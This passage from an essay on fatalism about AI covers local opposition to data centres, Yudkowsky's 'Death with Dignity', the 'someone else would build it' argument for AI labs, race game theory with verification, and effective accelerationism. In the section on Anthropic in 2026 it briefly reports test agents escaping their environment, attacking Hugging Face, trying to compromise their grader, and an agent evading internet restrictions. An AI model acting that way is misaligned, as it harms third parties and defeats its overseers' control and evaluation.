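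Limiting one's own use of AI doesn't limit other people's. A policyholder can refuse to use chatbots and still have no say in whether her insurer uses AI to assess her claim. *Down with AI doom* (Devlin, 2026) quotes a respondent who saw "a vast difference between stopping using AI and stopping being exposed to AI". Devlin, who co-wrote the report the quote comes from, therefore doubts that people can meaningfully consent to the technology.

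The 70% figure does not show that most people are resigned, because someone who cannot avoid cars can still campaign for a speed limit. In April 2026 the polling company Opinium ran a separate survey for *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), from The Policy Institute at King's College London. About two-thirds of the public wanted AI companies closely regulated even if that slowed development, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*. Many people seem to feel unable to escape AI but still want somebody to steer it.

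Devlin recommends acting together, through lawsuits, protests, letters to MPs and decisions about what to buy. The clearest test of this approach so far is the opposition to data centres in the United States. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March 2026. Data Center Watch's total for 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the same three months.

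The headline figure probably overstates what the protesters achieved. It combines cancelled projects with delayed ones, and delaying a centre by six months is a much smaller victory than stopping it. Projects also run late for reasons other than opposition. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) describes a forecast by the research firm Sightline Climate that up to half of the data centres due to open worldwide in 2026 could be late, partly because of limited power supplies and shortages of grid equipment. Some of the projects on Data Center Watch's list might have stalled anyway. A company that loses in one county can also build in another, where the residents may be poorer or less organised.

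Even so, the residents' case suggests that ordinary people have some influence. Legislators proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states, and Data Center Watch says that Maine came within one House vote of adopting one. Most of the objections concern electricity, water and noise, so the residents may only want projects moved. They also argue about who pays. Fortune quotes one resident who told local media that the utility's customers, not the developer, pay to improve infrastructure.

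Residents have more say over data centres than over the rest of AI. A data centre needs land, power lines and usually a permit, so there is often a public meeting where people can object before anyone builds it, whereas companies hold no such meeting before training a new model. People may therefore be right that they can't control what AI companies develop, but wrong to feel powerless over where those companies build, what the companies pay for electricity and what laws they must obey.

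### Expecting to lose and trying anyway

Eliezer Yudkowsky had worried about superintelligence for about two decades when he published "Death with Dignity" on the forum LessWrong on 1 April 2022. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make a very powerful AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Since he believed humanity would not survive, he said people should help it die with slightly more dignity. Readers could take the post as an April Fools' joke, but his later writing has been almost as bleak.

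Yudkowsky defined dignity as whatever improves the odds of survival, although his title sounds like a recommendation to accept death quietly. When an imagined reader asked whether he meant that people should stop fighting a hopeless battle, he dismissed the idea as ridiculous because giving up would not improve the odds. He also warned that desperate people might be drawn to reckless or unethical schemes, which he thought would usually make matters worse.

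He proposed measuring dignity on a logarithmic scale. The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and each doubling of the odds earns one "bit" of dignity. Raising the chance from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 earns about one bit, as does raising it from 50% to 67%. In a world of 8 billion people, the first improvement saves 800,000 lives on average and the second saves about 1.3 billion, so the scale is a poor measure of how much good somebody has done. But it ranks a person's options in the same order as ranking them by their chances of success, and it gives someone who expects to fail a way to see progress.

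Yudkowsky did stop expecting researchers to solve alignment in time, but he turned to policy instead of resigning himself to the outcome. In January 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had co-founded to work on alignment, put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. They want an international treaty under which inspectors would monitor large collections of advanced chips, and governments willing to use force as a last resort to uphold it.

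His forecast may be badly wrong. Many AI researchers think extinction is much less likely than he does, and if they are right, a ban could deprive people of cures and wealth while making them little safer. His tone may also work against his aims, since some readers will remember his claim that survival is unattainable and forget what he said about the odds. But his example shows that people can expect to lose without concluding that they may stop trying, or that they may as well help build the thing they fear.

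### Acceptance and its limits

The Stoics gave the best-known argument for accepting what we cannot change. Epictetus began his *Handbook* by dividing things into those that are up to us, such as our judgements and desires, and those that are not, such as our bodies, property and reputations. He taught that people who set their hearts on the second kind make themselves miserable and easy to control. This is good advice for a clerk who lies awake worrying about an AI system that a company on another continent is training, because her worry has no effect on the system.

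The advice is harder to apply when control is uncertain or shared. A clerk can influence whether her union wins an agreement on severance pay, but she doesn't control it. Epictetus would say that her effort is up to her and the result is not. Someone who uses the Stoic division to excuse not trying is mistakenly treating her own effort as outside her control.

Epictetus admired Helvidius Priscus, a Stoic senator who understood this. When the emperor Vespasian told him to stay away from the Senate, Helvidius replied that Vespasian could expel him, but that as long as he was a senator he had to attend and say what he thought right. When Vespasian threatened to kill him, Helvidius said that each of them would do his own part. Epictetus imagined someone asking what good one man had done against an emperor, and answered that Helvidius had set a fine example. Vespasian did have him killed. Few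 people would say that Helvidius was obliged to go so far, but he did not treat his expectation of defeat as an excuse to stay away.

People with much less power usually do no wrong if they give up. Suppose one of the forty clerks works full time, cares for her father, and decides not to join a campaign she thinks will fail. The campaign would take hours she needs, her absence will hardly affect it, and she will bear part of the loss herself. It would be perverse for the engineer who automated her job to blame her for not resisting harder.

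Her position changes if the others ask only for a signature, and the company will negotiate once thirty of the forty clerks have signed. Signing is almost no burden to her, and she may be pessimistic only because she expects the others to be, so she owes it to them to at least be willing to sign if enough of them do. She also shouldn't tell them the effort is hopeless unless she has good evidence, since they may believe her.

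The philosopher Bernard Boxill argued in *Self-Respect and Protest* (1976) that people who suffer an injustice can have reason to protest even when they do not expect to end it, because protesting affirms that they have rights. This explains why a futile protest can be worth making, but someone too tired to protest has not wronged anybody. A clerk may also keep her self-respect in other ways.

Legislators have a stronger duty than other citizens to keep trying to steer AI, partly because they are more likely to succeed. A senator who gives up abandons the interests of people who cannot vote on the bill themselves, whereas a clerk who gives up mostly abandons her own. The senator also asked for the job and has staff who can find out whether a measure is really hopeless. Most importantly, a legislature can bind every company at once, as Parliament could have bound the weavers' employers.

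A senator need not fight for every measure. One who spends a year on a pause that has ten supporters may lose a licensing law that could have passed. Blumenthal could defend himself this way, but only if he has counted the votes rather than assumed that a gold rush cannot be stopped. A senator who drops a pause for good reasons still has to consider what else the law could change, including who pays if the experts who wanted the pause turn out to be right.

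### Treating catastrophe as destined

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks people can use a belief in fate to prevent a disaster. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), he argued that people often know a catastrophe is likely but do nothing until it happens, mainly because they don't really believe it. His remedy, which he calls enlightened doomsaying, is to treat the catastrophe as already fixed and let the horror of it move people to act now.

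This leads to a paradox. If people prevent the catastrophe, it was never in the future, so the belief that moved them was false. The belief could be true only if nothing they did could have prevented the catastrophe. The biblical prophet Jonah had a similar problem. He told the people of Nineveh that their city would fall in forty days. They repented, God spared them, and Jonah was angry that his prophecy had not come true.

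Dupuy accepts that a flat prediction of doom turns out false if it leads people to prevent the doom. A forecast that everyone believes must describe a future that people will still bring about after hearing it. So he treats the catastrophe as our destiny but leaves a small chance that some accident might keep us from it. His model is nuclear deterrence. He thinks the superpowers avoided nuclear war because it seemed fated, and that near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis kept it believable.

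The gap keeps the proposal from contradicting itself, but it also makes the catastrophe much less a matter of fate, because if people might still escape it, it is not bound to happen whatever they do. The proposal then amounts to a very serious warning, and Dupuy's claim becomes psychological: people respond better to a disaster they picture as certain than to one they picture as probable.

Research on frightening messages only partly supports that claim. In 2000, Kim Witte and Mike Allen reviewed about a hundred studies of such messages, mostly about health. They found that strong fear changed people's behaviour most when the message also convinced them that they could do something effective about the danger. Otherwise, people tended to protect themselves from the fear, for example by denying the threat. Dupuy may be right that probabilities leave people unmoved, but if a prophet convinces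 them that disaster is certain, they may give up, as Blumenthal gave up on a pause. Yudkowsky and Soares begin their title with "if". Dupuy might want to remove it to make the threat more vivid, but readers would then have no reason to think that a ban could help.

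## AI companies that build because others would

Several of the companies trying to build superintelligence began with the argument that somebody was going to build it anyway. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to say that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI. "If it's going to happen anyway," he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2021 a group who had left OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In a statement that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic has described its work as a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company says, it is better for developers who focus on safety to be among those building the most capable models than to leave that to others.

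The replaceability argument holds that doing something harmful makes no difference, or does less harm, because someone else would otherwise do it. The engineer who automates claims work might argue that her rivals would automate it if she didn't. AI companies make the same argument for building a technology that some of their own staff think could kill everyone.

Consistent with this argument, OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a careful project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, the company would stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI has not so far done this for Anthropic or anyone else.

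### Anthropic's position in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He thought that if one company didn't build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if every democracy held back, authoritarian countries would continue. He saw room only for "a slight moderation", in which democracies could deny autocracies advanced chips and the machines that make them, then use some of the resulting lead to build more carefully.

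In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor reported that under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This follows from Amodei's reasoning in January, since pausing achieves little if a rival is about to build the same thing. But it also means the pledge doesn't apply when the race is closest. Earlier in February, Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models within an hour of each other, according to Transformer's *Going in blind*.

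By June, Amodei wanted a government agency with the power to block dangerous models. In July, he and senior researchers from OpenAI and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, they said that industry, government and society might need the option to buy time, and warned that any company trying to do so alone would face competitive pressure.

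The same month, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their closed environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and tried to compromise the system that was grading them, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, the company said it would pause training and other work on its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. By late November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*.

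These pauses are evidence that a company can stop for a while without waiting for its rivals to stop too. OpenAI paused and was still releasing some of the most capable models two months later. The pauses are much weaker evidence about long stops, because a company can make up for a few lost weeks, and OpenAI was fixing its own security rather than waiting for alignment research to catch up.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote on 12 September that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, though he did not propose halting training. His reasons were that progress had become much faster now that AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He proposed that companies let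 outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and speed limits, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states.

In eight months Amodei had gone from calling a substantial slowdown untenable to calling a slowdown necessary, although nobody had found a way to make China stop. The main change was in his view of the danger and of what people could do with more time. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He had allowed in January that stronger evidence might justify stronger action, so this isn't a simple reversal. But it suggests that he called a slowdown untenable partly because he judged that it wasn't yet worth the drawbacks,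 and people can revise that kind of judgement in a way they can't revise a fact about what is possible.

Altman agreed within a day and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk also backed Amodei, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model protects the public from anyone who would misuse it, but doesn't address Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

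President Donald Trump refused. He said "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. He later said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Both governments nevertheless agreed in late September on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. A few days later, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but no law enforces the accord. Amodei welcomed it but warned that one company breaking its promises would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

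On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, submit it to independent tests and admit evaluators. They would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. The government could block a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. Anthropic planned to try a 14-day wait itself, and had postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

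### No difference, less harm, or influence

An AI developer who says that someone else would build it anyway may mean that refusing would make no difference, that she will do less harm than whoever would take her place, or that she can influence other developers by working alongside them. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

The claim of "no difference" is the hardest to establish, because somebody else would have to do the same thing, in the same way, by the same date. Amodei's phrase was "nearly as fast", which implies some delay. If an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, a few months would have some value too, but only if people use the time.

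Even if other companies would build AI anyway, that may not excuse a company for building it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so each gunman can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that excused them, nobody would have wronged him. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself. He identifies the people who together did the harm as the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. In the case of AI, that group might be four or five companies, and each would still belong to it even if the others would have gone ahead alone.

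Another of Parfit's cases is more helpful to Anthropic. A villain has tricked a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. A bystander can save someone else's life, but only by an act that will also kill the poisoned man at once, without pain. Parfit thinks the bystander should do it. A company might say that its rivals have made the danger unavoidable and that it is rescuing what it can. But the bystander's defence depends on the man having already drunk the poison. Anthropic's rivals have not yet built the thing it fears, and they could still stop, or a government could stop them. Two companies that each treat the other's future conduct as settled are more like the gunmen.

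Most people who work on AI or invest in it are among many thousands, and they are more likely to say that their own share is too small to matter. Jonathan Glover answered this argument in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. The bandits begin to feel guilty, so on their next raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, so the villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has taken a noticeable amount from anyone. It would be absurd to call the second raid harmless.

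Glover's example shows that dividing a harm among many people doesn't make it disappear. It doesn't deal with replacement, because a bandit who stays at home leaves a hundred beans in the village, one in each bowl. If another bandit would take his place, the villagers lose just as many beans whether or not he goes, and we need Parfit's example of the gunmen to explain what is wrong with going. An AI researcher is usually in both situations, since her share of the work is small and the company can hire someone else to do most of it.

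The best-known example of the claim of doing less harm is in Bernard Williams's *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a newly qualified chemist, is in poor health, has small children and can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague says the research will go on without him, and the man who would otherwise get the job has no such scruples and would pursue the research with more zeal. Utilitarians judge acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare, so they would probably tell George to accept. Williams thought this was wrong. He argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that George can't be expected to set aside the convictions he lives by whenever other people's conduct makes that useful.

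Not everyone will side with Williams. Someone living where the weapons might be used would presumably rather George took the job and did it badly. But the example shows that the colleague's argument, even if its factual claims are all true, leaves out the important point that George would be helping to make the weapons.

George's colleague expects him to do less harm than the other man because he would work more slowly. A careful AI company that means to lead can't reduce harm in this way, because it has to advance at least as fast as the careless ones. Its entry may therefore make things worse. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 12% if a careless company leads and 8% if a careful one does. A careful newcomer with an even chance of taking the lead lowers the average risk to 10%. But if the extra competition leaves everyone less time for safety work, and so adds 3 percentage points whoever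 leads, the newcomer has raised the risk to 13%. On these invented figures, it should enter only if it adds less than 2 points.

Finally, a builder who claims influence needs to show that others behave better because of her, and that she couldn't have achieved this without building. Amodei calls his version the "Race to the Top". When people accept jobs at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators is a clearer example, because it came the day Amodei asked for it. But Amodei accepts that the method still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a race to the top has limited value if even the best company's practices are inadequate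 and it is also racing to superintelligence. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, also influences the companies without building any frontier models.

### Did the newcomers speed up the race?

Altman wanted OpenAI to get there before Google, but the two companies have spurred each other on. Google declared a "code red" in response to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Three years later, when Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on important tests, Altman declared a code red too. According to the newsletter *AI Roundup 147*, OpenAI set aside work on advertising and shopping to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, with daily calls and temporary staff transfers.

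Anthropic has a better defence for its early years. It had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 and has said that it held back partly for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI set one off a few months later anyway, which is good evidence that one company's restraint may achieve little when another is close behind. It is also evidence that a company can start a race.

In March 2023 Musk signed the open letter asking companies to pause, and in July he launched xAI, which he presented as a safer alternative to OpenAI and Google. By then, three competing companies had been founded partly to keep AI out of careless hands. Much of the progress would have come without them as computing got cheaper, but they probably made some of it happen sooner. Amodei now writes that being ahead "accelerates the field".

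In November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers had spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The researchers thought AI's help with research caused much of the increase. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's uncertainty range as 1.3 to 3 times, and METR warned that the increase might be limited to clearly specified tasks, which are easy to grade. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

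At twice its old pace, Anthropic makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in 104 weeks. If the delay to its next model stopped all progress for six weeks, it would still make 92 weeks' worth. The true reduction is probably smaller, because the delay stops only part of the work. The delay may still make the model safer, because Anthropic says it is using the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.

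### The race as a game

The earlier example of two companies deciding whether to race gave two games, depending on whether racing alone was worth 5 or 3. The table shows one company's payoffs in each game. The other company's payoffs are the same, with the roles reversed.

| What the companies do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 4 | 4 |
| It races and its rival slows down | 5 | 3 |
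| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It slows down and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and each gets 2, when each would have got 4 if both had slowed down. In the assurance game, both will slow down if each is confident that the other will, and neither then has a reason to switch to racing.

A company that says it races because others do is describing the assurance game. If it would race even against a rival that had slowed down, the rival's conduct isn't its real reason. The July statement fits the assurance game, since its signatories wanted the option of slowing down but worried about doing it alone. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all backed pacing in September, though Jensen Huang of Nvidia had spoken against it two days earlier.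 But such declarations are easy to make, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also like its rivals to slow down. Karpf (2026), who denies that anything about AI's future is inevitable, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public on the promise of a $30 trillion market.

The danger affects which game the companies are playing. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 if it goes well, but there is a one in four chance of losing control of the AI, which would reduce that value to zero. Racing alone is then worth 3.75 on average, less than the 4 from slowing down together, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than losing the race would reach the same conclusion at a much lower risk. Executives who believe their own warnings therefore have a selfish as well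 as a moral reason to want a joint slowdown.

Governments may see the game differently. If Trump means that whoever wins AI wins everything, he sees a prize worth racing for even if China holds back. Amodei would slow China down with export controls and then use part of the American lead to slow down at home, since a country that is a year ahead can slow down by six months without anyone's agreement. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests. If he is right, China is a poor reason for American companies not to slow down a little, and their main obstacle is competition with one another.

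### Checking that a rival has slowed down

Verification can make an agreement worth keeping even in a prisoner's dilemma. Let *v* be the chance that a company discovers its rival's cheating early enough to race too, so that both end up with 2. A company that cheats can expect 5(1 − *v*) + 2*v*. That is less than the 4 it would get by keeping the agreement if *v* is more than one-third, so on these figures inspectors would not have to catch every breach.

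In the assurance game, a company races because it suspects its rival will, not because it is tempted to race alone. Without any checks, as in the earlier example, slowing down is better only if the rival is less than one-third likely to race. If each company has a 50% chance of catching the other racing, then racing alone is worth 2.5 on average, and slowing down while the rival races is worth 1. A company should then slow down even if it thinks there is a 59% chance that its rival will race. The case for racing is therefore much weaker when companies can inspect one another, whichever game they are in.

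Amodei considers embedded evaluators the main way to check on AI companies, likening them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. How well they work depends on what they can see and whom they can tell. Mowshowitz says the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect. Anthropic also removed a good deal from METR's published report. McCandlish said the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but that the details might show competitors how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the cuts mean outsiders have to take more on trust.

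There are also doubts about the evaluators' independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says METR receives money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. It also reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Chan and Huamani write that METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though it accepts free use of their models. Neither arrangement shows that anyone has hidden anything, but a rival deciding whether to slow down, or the Chinese government, would want evaluators whom Anthropic had not chosen.

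In November OpenAI published figures for the perplexity of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and suggested that companies could use it to pace their progress. This would give them a number to compare, but the figures cover only pretraining, and a company can make a model much more capable in later training.

Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may also break the law. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that American courts could treat such an agreement as competitors restricting output. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption from competition law a ruse, and The American Conservative fears that the rules Amodei wants would crush new companies. Whether they would depends on whom the rules cover. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*,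 Anthropic's June proposal would apply only to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Legislators could also bind every large developer by law without granting the exemption, and they could make the law stricter than the companies would like.

### Leaving and staying

On 8 September, four days before Amodei called for a slowdown, Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and accused both of racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he said many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the stakes. He said people at Anthropic had, but believed that if they didn't get there first, someone less careful would.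 Coxon called this a "hubristic gamble" and said a company shouldn't be making it from inside its own chat system.

His colleagues largely accepted his description. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill everyone in the next decade at over 10%, according to Insider.gr. Like Hubinger, Amodei stayed at Anthropic, though he said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

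Coxon's absence probably hasn't slowed Anthropic much, since the company can hire other people to do pretraining. His public statements may have mattered more. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts, and Alberto credits him with bringing AI safety worries into the mainstream. We can't tell whether he influenced Amodei, who had already signed the July statement. Other researchers can't count on having the same effect, because the next one to resign will probably get less attention.

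Whether someone should stay depends a good deal on the job. A careful person doing Hubinger's work may notice a danger that a less careful one would miss. The same care makes much less difference in pretraining, where success means a more capable model, whoever achieves it. So George's colleague would have a stronger argument for keeping Hubinger than for keeping Coxon. The argument isn't conclusive even for Hubinger, because alignment research also makes models easier to sell and may reassure people who ought to be worried.

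If everyone with scruples resigns, only people without them will remain. That is a serious objection to resigning one at a time, but employees can also act together. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just dismissed, and he returned within days. Researchers could make a similar threat about safety, for example by refusing to start a training run until outside evaluators had approved it. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes Coxon urging researchers to "call for different conditions". He also said he was optimistic that the American companies could coordinate, so his reason for leaving was not that he thought the race was unstoppable.

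### What a builder who blames the race owes

If George takes the job only because a worse man would get it, he should want a treaty that would close his laboratory along with everyone else's, and it would be very odd for him to lobby against one. An AI company that justifies a dangerous act by its rivals' conduct likewise has a stronger duty to try to change that conduct than if it had some other justification. Its duty is also stronger than most people's because it profits from the race and legislators listen to it.

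Anthropic has made some of this effort. It admitted evaluators before any law required it to, delayed its next model, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. It has also supported laws that would bind it, including a power to block its models. But in the autumn a leak revealed a draft bill that it had shown to some congressional offices. The draft would have overridden some state laws and left out Amodei's ideas on pacing. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said these ideas were so new that the company was still working out how to turn them into law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz accepted that a company circulating a bill need not include everything it wants, but he took this draft as a sign that Anthropic would be roughly content with a compromise he found unacceptable. By the end of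 November, Amodei was asking for a federal law that set a minimum and left states free to go further.

Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic plans to wait only 14 on its own. The shorter wait is defensible if Anthropic would lose its place by waiting longer alone. But it could publicly promise to wait 90 days whenever OpenAI and Google did the same and let evaluators confirm it. The promise would give them a reason to agree, and Anthropic would lose nothing if they refused.

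Mowshowitz also asks Amodei a question he takes from the writer Scott Alexander: would an indefinite pause be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it? Amodei has given three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states might build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first is about what others would do. If the other two would lead him to reject a pause that everyone joined, then Anthropic is building AI because it thinks doing so is worth the risk, not merely because others would, and it has to justify that judgment to the people who would bear the risk.

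Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. An American law wouldn't stop a company in China, so a builder who races only because rivals do could still oppose the bill. But he should then press the American and Chinese governments for a treaty that would make the ban safe to accept.

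## Effective accelerationism and the case for AI successors

Some people would want AI companies to continue even if every rival agreed to stop, because they think AI development is good in itself. Effective accelerationists want technology and markets to develop as fast as possible, and some believe that physics supports this. Successionists welcome AI succession, in which AI replaces humanity as the leading form of intelligence. Neither group needs to argue that someone else would develop the technology anyway, though members of both often add that nobody could prevent it.

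### A movement that began on Twitter

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in May 2022, when a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced it, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about AI. Jezos later recalled that he and his friends had bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety, according to diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). In December 2023, Forbes revealed that he was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

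In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (July 2022), Verdon and others describe capitalism as a form of intelligence that moves resources to whoever uses them best, and they want to hurry it towards a "technocapital singularity". Both ideas go back to Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Land celebrated capitalism as a machine escaping human control, and wrote in his essay *Meltdown* that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

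Verdon partly accepts this. The *Notes* state no particular allegiance to biological life, and predict that consciousness will have to move into something other than living bodies to reach the stars. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" but insists that the machine "works for us". He lists Land and Beff Jezos among his patron saints.

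*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) points out that accelerationists have built few formal organisations. By 2026 their ideas had influence mostly through investors and politicians with similar aims. Verdon runs a chip company, Extropic. Andreessen's firm, which invests in AI companies, helped fund Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. President Trump's refusal to slow AI down is close to what accelerationists want, though he talks about winning rather than entropy. The heads of AI companies are harder to place. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) analysed 14 texts they published between 2017 and 2025 and found that their faith in technology generally grew after the launch of ChatGPT, but that they differed widely.

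### From thermodynamics to a duty

Dissipating energy means turning it from a form that can do work, such as sunlight or petrol, into waste heat. The argument in the *Notes* is roughly as follows.

1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so as to capture and dissipate more of that energy.
2. Life began in this way, and evolution favours living things that do it better.
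3. Intelligent beings do it better still, and so do the companies and markets they form.
4. So the universe favours futures with larger and smarter civilisations.
5. So we should help to bring those futures about sooner.

The first two steps draw on the work of the physicist Jeremy England. He started from a result that other physicists had proved in the 1990s. If a process releases heat *Q* into surroundings at temperature *T*, then

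probability of running forwards ÷ probability of running backwards = e^(*Q*/*kT*)

where *k* is a constant of nature. When *Q* is ten times *kT*, the process is about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards. (This is why nobody sees a burnt match turn back into a fresh one.) In 2013 England applied the result to things that copy themselves. He showed that something which multiplies quickly and seldom comes apart again must produce at least a certain amount of entropy, usually by giving off heat.

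That is a minimum, and it doesn't follow that systems that dissipate more energy do better. A car needs fuel to climb a hill, but burning more fuel doesn't necessarily take it higher. In 2015 England went further and proposed that matter under a steady supply of energy can come to look well suited to absorbing it, which he called dissipative adaptation. His equation for comparing two possible outcomes includes the energy that the matter absorbs and dissipates on the way to each, how stable each outcome is, and how easily matter can reach it. Dissipation therefore determines which outcome is more likely only when the other factors are roughly equal. England and his colleagues have found the effect in some simulations, but in a 2021 experiment with small robots that flapped their arms, the robots settled into the patterns in which they jostled one another least. Systems that dissipate more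 and more energy are physically possible, but there is no general law of physics that the universe favours them.

More dissipation doesn't mean more civilisation either. A house fire gives off more heat in an hour than the bodies of the family living there do in several years. Accelerationists can answer that the family's descendants may one day use the energy of whole stars. But stars already turn their fuel into light and heat without help. Our descendants could only change what the energy does before it dissipates, for example by using it to keep minds running. Anyone who prefers that outcome must care about minds for some reason other than the heat they produce.

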